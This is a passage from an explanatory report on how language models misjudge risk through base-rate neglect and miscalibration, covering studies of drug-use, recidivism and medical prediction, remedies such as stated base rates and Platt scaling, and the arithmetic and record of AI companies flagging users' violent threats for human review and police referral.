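|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 65% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training on the surveys | 65% | 0.50 | 68% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the surveys | 82% | 0.79 | 79% | 0.73 |
| LightGBM, a conventional method | 80% | 0.87 | 80% | 0.88 |
| LAMI, Li and colleagues' own system | 82% | 0.88 | 81% | 0.88 |

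The untrained model appears to have labelled almost everyone a non-user. Its accuracy matches what it would get by always answering "no", and its other scores on the first survey imply that it flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of the drug users. On the second survey, its precision averaged over both answers is exactly half its accuracy, as it would be if every answer were "no". A reported recall of 53% doesn't fit this pattern and may be a mistake.

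The model may have been able to rank people by risk despite its AUC of 0.50. On the first survey, the AUC equals the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity to two decimal places of a percentage point, which suggests that Li and colleagues calculated it from yes-or-no labels. When nearly all the labels are the same, the AUC is close to 0.50 even if the underlying scores rank people well, as the tuned Gemma 7B's scores did in the census study.

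The wording may have encouraged "no" answers. The prompt ended with the question "can you infer whether this user uses illicit drugs?" and allowed only "Yes" or "No". A "no" could mean that the person doesn't use drugs, or that the person's survey answers are not enough to tell. The prompt also gave no base rate or time period, although the second survey's label covered the past year.

The same model has ranked people and things reasonably well on other data. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B had an average AUC of about 0.70 on 32 public datasets without any training examples, not far below that of a specialised statistical model given 16 examples from each dataset. The average is somewhat inflated because they replaced every AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, so 0.4 became 0.6. In their synthetic tests, the models' performance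 fell close to chance as the data became more complex. The drug surveys, with 88 and 349 questions, may be difficult for the same reason.

The trained models' AUC of 0.88 is weak evidence of how well anyone could judge the teenager in the opening example. Li and colleagues removed questions that directly revealed drug use, but the strongest remaining predictors included early use of alcohol, nicotine and vaping products and, in the second survey, friends' marijuana use. These are much closer to the outcome than poor grades or low mood, and the description of the teenager includes none of them.

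Li and colleagues describe two respondents who both had grades around C and parents who paid little attention to what they did. One also smoked, vaped, had several symptoms of depression and knew many students who got drunk every week, and LAMI answered "yes". The other had never smoked, vaped or drunk alcohol and reported no lasting sadness, and LAMI answered "no". Its explanation mentioned the weak grades and low monitoring but did not treat them as enough for a "yes". Li and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often LAMI answers "no" when some risk factors are present.

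### Thirty-one datasets

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 31 public datasets, with outcomes ranging from hospital deaths to flight delays. It used up to 1,000 records from each dataset and took predictions from the models' scores for the answer words. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24, compared with 0.71 and 0.17 for Llama.

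Many calibration curves lay entirely or almost entirely on one side of the line of perfect calibration. The study counted a curve as one-sided if it was on average at least 0.2 away from the line and never more than 0.1 beyond it on the other side. The scores for such a task are nearly all too high or nearly all too low, but they can still rank people correctly. For example, if a model multiplied everyone's odds by four, people with true risks of 10%, 30% and 60% would get scores of 31%, 63% and 86%.

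When a model's scores are consistently too high or consistently too low, a wrong base rate or base-rate neglect explains the pattern better than overreaction does. Comparing rare and common outcomes could help distinguish a wrong base rate from base-rate neglect, because only a wrong base rate should make scores too low for rare outcomes or too high for common ones.

The next table shows the AUC and then the calibration error for five medical outcomes.

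| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.92, 0.09 | 0.89, 0.14 | 0.86, 0.30 | 0.72, 0.54 |
| Malignant breast mass | 0.99, 0.04 | 0.81, 0.57 | 0.94, 0.43 | 0.96, 0.40 |
| High blood pressure | 0.75, 0.30 | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.71, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.09 |
| Sepsis within six hours | 0.66, 0.13 | 0.59, 0.03 | 0.60, 0.24 | 0.59, 0.34 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.49, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.19 | 0.50, 0.23 |

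Mistral ranked breast masses almost perfectly, but its scores were badly calibrated. For high blood pressure, it had the lowest AUC of the four models but the best calibration. No model could predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

Newer models still have these problems. *TRIAGE* (2026) tested language models on five sets of irregularly timed hospital measurements, and the models not trained on the task were the worst at ranking patients. Even GPT-5.1 scored 7 points below a specialised neural network on one set and 47 points below it on another, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The average calibration error of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, was 0.24, about the same as GPT-4o mini's median in the 31-dataset study.

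### Predicting where a model will do well

A school or hospital may want to know whether a model suits a task before it has collected any outcomes. The 31-dataset study tested several ways to predict this, and the best was to measure how much the model's scores vary from person to person. If a model gives everyone nearly the same score, it probably can't rank them. The standard deviation of the scores explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC across the datasets and 27% of the variation in Llama's.

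The study also tested this by having the models predict other columns in the same datasets, for a total of 316 tasks. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72 overall, and 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. A statistical model that used the full distribution of scores predicted the AUC somewhat better than their spread alone did.

Other methods were less reliable. Asking a model how well it would do helped somewhat with GPT-4o and hardly at all with the smaller models. Performance on other outcomes in the same dataset was also a poor guide, since differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC. A model that predicts pupils' grades well may therefore predict the same pupils' drug use poorly.

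A wide spread of scores suggests that a model ranks people well, but it doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. Calibrated scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 would have an AUC of roughly 0.9 or more, above GPT-4o mini's average of 0.84, so at least some of those widely spread scores must have been miscalibrated. A school could use the spread to reject an unsuitable model, but it would still need recorded outcomes to find out whether the model over-flags.

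### What decides the direction of the error

Whether a language model labels too many or too few people high-risk depends on the model, the outcome, the wording of the prompt and, probably, the base rate the model assumes. These results therefore don't support a general claim that language models over-flag or under-flag.

Even irrelevant changes to a prompt can change how many people a model flags. When Tan and colleagues added a photo of a face to each defendant's description, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 generally flagged fewer people. A placeholder image with no person in it had a similar effect. Instructing the models to ignore race, gender, age and other demographic characteristics drastically reduced Llama's flags and also lowered its accuracy. Part of that loss in accuracy could be a legitimate result of the instruction, because age helps to predict reoffending.

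The evidence on assumed base rates is less direct, but one of Mistral NeMo's answers shows how the wrong figure can enter a judgement. The model answered "yes" for a 61-year-old charged with driving on a suspended licence, and its explanation cited a statistic that 68.9% of prisoners released in 2005 were rearrested within three years. But the people in the test were awaiting trial, and the question covered two years. Replacing the true base rate of 47.6% with 68.9% multiplies everyone's odds by about 2.4. A correct score of 35% would then become 57%, and any correct score above 29% would lead to a "yes". The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the prompt also said that 16 of 20 judges had voted "yes".

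The right base rate for reoffending depends on the population, the follow-up period and what counts as reoffending. It was 28% for rearrest within three years in the youth survey and 47.6% within two years in Broward County. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo found that 39% of released prisoners returned to prison for a new offence within five years. The rate was 50% for those under 30 and 36% for those aged 30 or over. These figures exclude people imprisoned again for crimes that predate their first sentence, which sometimes happens because courts are slow. If a prompt uses the word "reoffend" without specifying these details, that alone can make a model's scores too high or too low.

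## What reduces over-flagging, and what it cannot fix

The easiest way to correct a wrongly assumed base rate is to state the right one in the prompt. Other remedies change how the model answers, rescale its scores afterwards, or use a different kind of model to do the scoring. Each of these remedies corrects only some errors.

### Stating the base rate

Suppose a model wrongly uses 40% as the base rate of adolescent drug use. If it correctly gives the teenager's overlapping indicators a combined likelihood ratio of 3, it will score him at 67%. If the prompt included the true figure of 15.1%, the same model would score him at 35%. This remedy requires a reliable base rate for the right population but no data on individuals.

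Supplying the base rate fails if the model gives it the wrong weight. GPT-4o gave it almost no weight in Li and Rui's test with stereotyped descriptions, while most of Laubrock's small tuned models gave it too much.

Accurate background information can make answers worse. Bini and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the next values of a randomly varying series from a chart. The models did this well, but when the prompt also gave the formula behind the series, their forecasts kept values high or low for too long. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may use such information better.

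### Counts, steps and several estimates

People solve Bayesian problems more often when the numbers are given as counts instead of percentages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have the outcome, and 90 of them test positive, as do 990 of the others. Finding the share of positives who have the outcome then takes only one addition and one division, 90/(90 + 990) = 90/1,080. Jhang also presented the fully specified problems as counts, but the six model configurations were already nearly perfect with percentages, so they had little room to improve.

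In a later experiment with four other configurations, 31% of responses repeated a percentage from the problem, while 5% repeated a count. Part of the difference arises because some counts, such as 990, are too large to be valid percentage answers. Less repetition doesn't guarantee better answers. When Jhang asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, fewer than 1% of responses repeated a percentage, but the average error rose by 6.8 percentage points.

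Asking for step-by-step arithmetic worked much better. The table shows the average error in percentage points for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6 in a November 2026 experiment.

| What the prompt asked for | Problems on Bayes' rule | Averaging the rates of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
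| Several estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Averaging several estimates cancels errors that vary at random, but not an error that all the estimates share. Estimates in a single reply also depend on one another. Asking for several estimates made the models more accurate at averaging but less accurate at Bayes' rule, so it is not a general remedy. Using the models' weights instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, while asking for the weights raised it by 2 to 3 points.

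Improvements seen in small pilots may not replicate. In a four-problem pilot, GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 19 points to 7 when it had to commit to one estimate and then list five others in order. A larger preregistered test on four models found no reliable average benefit from either requirement.

How the prompt divides up the reasoning also matters. Jhang tried a template with separate lines for the starting estimate, the shift due to the evidence and the final answer, plus an instruction not to copy the background percentages. It reduced Nemotron's error from 24 points to 17, but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25 and Gemma's from 11 to 15. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was within half a point on average in every format, which suggests that models that reason before answering need such a template least.

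All these problems state how common the evidence is in each group, but a description of a troubled teenager doesn't. The model has to estimate the likelihood ratios itself, and correct arithmetic can't fix a bad estimate. In tests on real people, reasoning can also eliminate false flags by making the model stop flagging anyone, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted rearrest.

### Asking for a probability before a label

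If a model gives a probability before its label, a user can see whether the label came from a high estimate or a low threshold. The probability may still be wrong, as GPT-4.1's estimates of student success were. Borchers and colleagues asked for those probabilities and the labels separately, so they did not test whether giving the probability first makes the label more accurate.

It is safer to ask the model only for the probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. The threshold is then the same for everyone, and the organisation using the tool has to choose it openly.

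### Telling the model to be rational

Bini and colleagues added one sentence to their prompts, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. Across twelve models from 2022 to 2024, this raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by 3.3 percentage points, which was only weakly significant. Only one of those ten questions was about base-rate neglect, so the effect on it could be zero. On questions about preferences, the sentence raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points, but it also made models more likely to report confidence above 0.9.

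More detailed advice did not help. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no effect on three questions about preferences. A summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29%.

In CogBias, Huang and colleagues found that prompts meant to counter bias lowered accuracy on judgement questions by 4.4%, although they greatly reduced models' tendency to choose the first option. Those questions also cover several other biases, so the drop may not apply to base rates in particular. Warnings may fail because they don't include the size of the error. A model that has scored the teenager at 80% might respond to a warning by lowering the score to 70% or 20%, and neither is close to 35%.

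Huang and colleagues also tried changing the models' internal activity directly. They compared activations under prompts that encouraged a bias with those under prompts that discouraged it, then shifted the activations away from the biased pattern. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, correcting judgement biases lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most chatbot users don't have.

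### Rescaling the scores

Instead of changing the prompt, an evaluator can compare a model's scores with recorded outcomes and correct them. The most common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log odds = a × model's log odds + b

Platt scaling has the same form as the calibration line derived earlier from Grether's equation, so it can undo a constant amount of base-rate neglect or overreaction even if we don't know which one occurred. In the original screening example, a model with α = 0.3 gave flagged people a score of 69% and everyone else 2.7%. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3.2 corrects those scores to 8.3% and 0.11%.

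The method works well on average. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to probabilities stated by the models. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four models without task-specific training, while no model's AUC changed by more than 0.003. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, the predicted one-year risk averaged 21.3% before scaling and 6.0% after it, matching the observed rate. The fitted a was almost exactly 1, so the correction divided everyone's odds by about five. People in the system's "high risk" tier still had only about twice the average risk, or roughly 12%.

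Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that the corrected risk never falls as the score rises. It merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, but the outcome occurs in 20%, 40% and 30% of them. Isotonic regression gives the lowest group 20% and the other two their average, 35%.

Isotonic regression's flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of cancer survival models, Platt scaling improved all three models in the main experiment, while isotonic regression failed in four of five test splits, probably because the samples were small. Isotonic regression also creates ties when it merges groups, which lowered the AUC for dementia in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026). With about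 100 labelled examples, *Pinocchio* (2026) reduced the calibration error of its estimates of language models' uncertainty from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression.

Both methods give the same correction to everyone with the same score. If a model scores two boys at 60%, one because he has strong indicators and the other because he talks a lot, they will still have the same score as each other after rescaling.

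### Moving scores to a population with a different base rate

A score that is correct in one population will be wrong in another where the outcome is rarer. Since posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, we can divide out the old prior odds and put in the new ones:

corrected odds = score's odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds)

For example, a score of 70% is odds of 2.33 to 1. If the score comes from a setting where half the people have the outcome, the source prior odds are 1. At a base rate of 5%, the target prior odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 0.123 and the probability is about 11%. At a base rate of 15.1%, the same score would become 29%.

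The correction requires no labelled individuals from the new population, but it requires a known base rate there, scores that were calibrated in the old population, and likelihood ratios that are the same in both. A chatbot's raw score usually fails the calibration requirement, because nobody knows which base rate it reflects.

In *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026) trained conventional models to predict which computer science students would fail or barely pass an exam, based on their activity in online exercises. The main analysis used models trained on a logic course with 104 students, 56% of them at risk. Platt scaling kept the scores fairly accurate in another course at the same university, where 62% were at risk. But in a logic course at a second university, where only 14% of 148 students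 were at risk, every model overstated the risk even after scaling. Platt scaling builds in the base rate of the course it is fitted on, which here was 56%.

The formula above would multiply each student's odds by about 0.13, turning a score of 80% into 34%. That would be right only if the indicators were equally informative in both courses, and they probably were not. The first university gave bonus points for exercises, while the second required a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and many students stopped doing exercises once they had enough. The models ranked students at the second university little better than chance. If a score carries no information there, the correct probability is 14% for everyone, and the corrected 34% is still more than double what it should be.

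Schwerter and colleagues also reset the threshold to match the share of at-risk students in the new course. This substantially improved the labels, though the AUC stayed the same. The reset assumed that this share was known in advance, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

### What no rescaling can change

Pollanen proves that rescaling can't improve the trade-off between finding cases and raising false alarms. Let S be a score, t a threshold, and f any strictly increasing function, so that a higher score always gets a higher corrected value. Then S is at least t exactly when f(S) is at least f(t). Using threshold f(t) on the corrected scores therefore flags the same people as using t on the original ones, so the sensitivity, the false positive rate and their ratio stay the same.

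Platt scaling with a positive slope a and the base-rate correction are both strictly increasing. Isotonic regression isn't, because it merges some scores into ties, but it changes the likelihood ratio only at thresholds that fall within a merged group. Pollanen notes that even more flexible methods can't beat the best trade-offs available in the original score.

Recalibration can still reduce over-flagging if the threshold stays the same. For the earlier classifier with inflated scores, it cuts the number of people flagged at a 5% threshold from 10,000 to 2,140, but 1,960 of the remaining flags are false. Recalibration leaves the classifier's likelihood ratio at 4.5, and at this base rate of 2%, a flag needs a ratio of 49 to be right half the time.

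Correcting the scores without reconsidering the threshold can also lead to under-flagging. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) predicted a behaviour change that 6% of users showed within a year. A threshold of 50% flagged almost nobody, while a threshold of 6% found most of the cases but also produced many false positives. When the outcome is this rare and the indicators are this weak, a tradeoff between missed cases and false positives is unavoidable.

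### Abstaining, and thresholds with guarantees

A model can also refer people with uncertain scores to a human reviewer instead of labeling them. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that scores nearer 0 or 1 tended to give more accurate labels, even when the scores were poorly calibrated. Withholding labels for middle scores should therefore reduce errors, but someone has to choose which scores count as middle.

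An obvious rule is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate in a labelled sample below a target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which an earlier rule of this kind has a true error rate of 20.8% against a limit of 20%. The most permissive threshold that passes tends to be one that passed by luck. Their method starts with a cautious threshold certified on separate data and relaxes it by a limited number of steps.

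Models answer fewer questions under the new method. With a 20% error limit, Qwen2.5-32B answered 77.5% of the questions on one benchmark and got 7.8% of those wrong. Under the earlier rule, it answered nearly all of them and got 16% wrong. On harder trivia questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.4% under the new method.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (October 2026) studied systems that must act on every case. Its method, Learn Then Test, can be applied to risk labels to limit the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. The evaluator tests a fixed list of thresholds in order on a fresh labelled sample. For each threshold, they calculate the probability of seeing so few missed cases if the true share were at the limit. If that probability is 10% or less, the threshold passes and they try the next. They stop at the first failure and use the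 most permissive threshold that passed.

On content moderation, safety and document-ranking tasks, Learn Then Test returned no threshold in 129 of 282 settings. When it did return one, the observed error exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings. Using the limit itself as the threshold, which would be safe if the scores were calibrated, failed in 42% of settings. Choosing a threshold that met the limit in the sample failed in 51.7%.

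When that happens, the system falls back on the cautious action, which in risk screening would be to flag everyone. A guarantee against missed cases can therefore increase over-flagging. An evaluator could instead limit the share of flags that are false, with flagging nobody as the fallback. For the classifier above, where 92% of flags are false, any reasonable limit would lead to no flags, which may be the right result.

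Error limits are also easy to satisfy when the outcome is rare. If 2.9% of adolescents attempt suicide in a year, a tool that flags nobody is wrong about only 2.9% of them and meets a 5% limit. A 1% limit would be stricter, but certifying it with 90% confidence takes at least 230 labelled people below the threshold if none of them is a missed case, or about 390 if one is. Both methods also assume that future cases come from the same population as the sample, so neither guarantee would have held at the second university.

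### Leaving the score to a statistical model

A language model can instead extract facts from a file, such as whether it mentions poor grades, and pass them to a statistical model trained on local outcomes. The statistical model learns the base rate from the data and allows for overlap between indicators such as low mood and poor grades.

One comparison in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* supports a version of this approach. A logistic regression used a language model's numerical summaries of each text instead of extracted facts. With 500 to 2,000 labelled examples per dataset, it was better calibrated than GPT-6-Luna on all six datasets and ranked cases better on five. The outcomes were common, occurring in 44% to 67% of cases.

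Extraction can still fail. Without examples in its prompt, Mixtral missed nearly all the suicide plans in the crisis chats. A fixed list of facts also omits some information, which may be why GPT-5 predicted rearrest better from parole transcripts than a statistical model did from administrative records.

The system should show the final score as a number instead of having the language model put it into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that pairing language models with statistical methods doesn't by itself correct how the models describe probabilities.

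### How much local data each remedy needs

Rewording a prompt requires no labelled data, but checking whether the rewording worked does. The other remedies need varying amounts of it. The table gives the sample sizes that studies used and the number of people with the outcome expected in a random sample of each size at a base rate of 2%.

| Remedy | Labelled cases used | Cases with the outcome at 2% |
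|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | None, if the base rate is known | n/a |
| Matching the share flagged to the base rate (Lin) | 40 | 0.8 |
| Platt scaling (*Pinocchio*) | About 100 | 2 |
| Guaranteed threshold (Learn Then Test) | 250 to 1,051 | 5 to 21 |
| Logistic regression on text summaries | 500 to 2,000 | 10 to 40 |

The small sample sizes above are encouraging only for common outcomes. Lin's 40 participants included about 12 who screened positive for depression. An evaluator would need about 600 labelled people to find 12 with an outcome that affects 2% of the population.

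With only a handful of cases, it is safer to fix the slope a at 1 in Platt scaling and estimate only the intercept b, so that the average score matches the base rate. This corrects over-prediction, but if the model also overreacts to the evidence, its scores will still be too spread out.

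## What happens after a person is flagged

When software flags someone, a person usually reads the evidence and decides whether to act. AI companies use this two-stage screening to look for users who may be planning violence. Such plans are so rare that most flags are false even when the software is very accurate.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. The 1,000 is invented, but the number of users is realistic, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. The software flags 90% of the people planning violence and 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 900 true flags and about a million false ones, so about 0.09% of the people flagged are planning violence (the PPV).

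The flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 900, but it raises the probability that a user is planning violence only from one in a million to about one in 1,100. Reviewers start from that probability, so for their reports to be right at least half the time, their findings must have a likelihood ratio of at least 1,111. If they recognise 90% of the true cases, they can wrongly confirm at most about 1 in 1,230 of the false ones.

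Few reviewers could do that in one reading, but several stages of review together might. Under the table's assumptions, each review confirms 90% of the true cases it receives and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | True cases remaining | False cases remaining | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flag | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| First review | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Closer investigation | 729 | 100 | 88% |

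Each stage also loses some true cases, so by the end the process has missed 271 of the 1,000 people planning violence.

The table is optimistic because it treats the mistakes at each stage as independent. If the software and the first reviewer both misread a dark joke or a piece of fiction, the investigator may well misread it too. If the investigator confirmed 20% of the remaining false cases instead of 1%, the final group would include 2,000 false cases, and only 27% of the group would be planning violence. An investigator gets little new evidence from rereading the conversation, and more from finding out whether the user owns a weapon or has threatened someone before.

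The workload depends on whether the false positive rate is measured per user or per conversation. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of users, a million reviews at five minutes each would occupy about 40 full-time reviewers for a year. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and each user has 100 conversations a year, there will be 100 million false flags and work for about 4,000 reviewers. Kucharski warns in *Small hallucinations, big problems* that when language models search news reports for rare events, checking the false flags can use up much of the time the models save.

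### When people trust the flag

These calculations assume that reviewers give a flag the right weight. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that accepting an AI system's suggestion without considering other information is a form of base-rate neglect. They treat the suggestion as the evidence in Bayes' rule.

In the example above, a flagged user has a 0.09% chance of planning violence. Someone who ignores the prior probability might assume that the user was as likely as not to be planning violence before being flagged, which would give 99.9%. Someone who mistakes the software's sensitivity for the chance that a flagged user is planning violence would say 90%.

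Mikhaylova and colleagues also criticise the common advice to rely on a system about as often as it is accurate. The software in the example classifies 99.9% of users correctly, but 99.9% of its flags are false.

One proposal is to ask reviewers for their own probability before showing them the system's suggestion, then calculate the posterior probability from that estimate and the system's error rates. This was a prototype design with no test results. It could also backfire in threat reviews. If a reviewer bases the estimate on the same messages that triggered the flag, combining it with the flag's likelihood ratio counts those messages twice. The starting estimate would have to come from elsewhere, such as the rate among all users.

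Even a reviewer who knows that most flags are false may confirm one for fear of being blamed if they dismiss it and the person carries out an attack.

An experiment by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, offers evidence of how people respond to a system that names a rare outcome too often. The researchers asked 46 adults in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that did not clearly distinguish the three. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI tool's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

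Each participant used two conventional classifiers, judging 60 patients with each. One classifier was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the other on data that was about 90% dengue cases, which made it diagnose dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each classifier was right exactly half the time.

| Average result | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
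|---|---|---|
| Switched to the tool's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the tool was wrong | 58% | 75% |
| Effect of advice on the odds of answering "dengue" rather than "cold" | × 0.79 | × 1.58 |

Participants followed the dengue-heavy tool less often than the balanced one, whether it was right or wrong, but its advice still moved their answers towards dengue. Over the 60 patients, even the answers they gave before seeing its advice on each patient drifted towards dengue, whereas with the balanced tool those answers drifted away from dengue. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the tool's bias and people's own base-rate neglect reinforcing each other.

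The experiment drew its patients from a dataset with equal numbers of each disease, although participants had read that colds were far more common. Anyone who relied on those stated base rates would have answered "cold" nearly every time and often been marked wrong. Some of the participants' reluctance to follow a tool that predicted dengue so often may therefore have been good use of the base rate.

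Von Felten and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notably neglect the base rate of dengue before seeing any advice, because they chose dengue less often than a cold. But participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. That seems far too often for a disease that had only six reported locally acquired cases in Europe, according to the instructions.

The experiment suggests that a reviewer who reads flags about violent threats all day might come to think that planned violence is common, or might dismiss a true flag because so many earlier ones were false. Either effect could be much larger or smaller for trained staff.

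### Reports to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts or conversations for trained staff to read in context. The staff can dismiss the flagged material, ban the user or escalate the case. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a means or a time. For suicide risk, which models can overrate or underrate, OpenAI describes other responses, such as crisis resources and alerts to a teenager's parents.

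On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. The company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Such a small number suggests that OpenAI refers only a small fraction of what its software flags, but it doesn't show that the referrals are accurate or that few people are missed. If 1,000 users were planning violence, as in the example, 200 referrals would leave at least 800 of them unreported.

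OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, for instance if they showed that he was writing a story with ChatGPT.

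Anthropic also combines automated monitoring with human review, which led to an arrest in Florida in autumn 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company told the police. She now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she described using AI like a "diary".

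This case reportedly involved explicit threats rather than weak indicators such as poor grades and low mood. Stating an intention to attack a named place and then mentioning a new gun is presumably much stronger evidence than any of the teenager's indicators. Even so, the charge concerns the written threat, so a conviction would not establish that she was planning an attack.

Other reports to the police have had ambiguous results. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) describes a Claude user in San Francisco who claimed in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested or charged him. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, police in South Korea visited a man who had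 threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude and found no dangerous materials. Finding no weapon makes a planned attack less likely but doesn't establish what someone intended.

### Missed warnings and wrongful reports

Reporting too few people can lead to deaths. Months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations for human review, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the police because the conversations, which were about gun violence, did not meet its threshold for a referral. British Columbia is now suing the company.

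The shooter had been flagged, so better detection alone would not have led to a report, but a lower threshold for referral might have. Whether the threshold was too high depends partly on how many other users had equally worrying conversations and never hurt anyone. Reporting all of them would be easy to defend if there were ten, but if there were 100,000, it would have sent the police to the homes of 100,000 people who were not going to attack anyone.

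People who are wrongly reported may be searched, detained or charged, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in crisis. Some people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them, including to a chatbot that might have encouraged them to get help.

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful report, the threshold for reporting someone is a 1% chance that they are a real threat. In the example, the software's flag alone falls below that threshold (0.09%), but the first review raises the chance to 7.5%, which would allow a report even though more than nine in ten of the people reported would be innocent. A company that found this unacceptable would have to give more weight to wrongful reports or investigate further before reporting anyone.

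Some responses don't involve the police. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and it may pause an account after several such endings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It is also limiting teenagers' access to practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI can apply this limit without judging which teenagers are dangerous, but it still has to predict which users are teenagers.

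### Which error rates can be calculated

Outsiders would need figures from every stage of this kind of screening to calculate how often it goes wrong. The table compares the figures they would need with what appears on the two companies' transparency pages and in OpenAI's October announcement.

| Figure needed | What it would help to calculate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users or conversations flagged for violence | How often the software flags | Not given | Not given |
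| Flags reviewed, and the decisions | Share of flags that reviewers confirm | Not given | Not given |
| Referrals to police | Share of reviewed cases reported | Over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 | Not given |
| Outcomes of referrals | PPV of a referral | Not given | Not given |
| Attackers who used the service but were not reported | Sensitivity of the whole process | Not given | Not given |

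Both companies publish other enforcement figures. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The emergency figure does not include OpenAI's own referrals to the authorities.

Anthropic's figures on banned accounts come closest to an error rate. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

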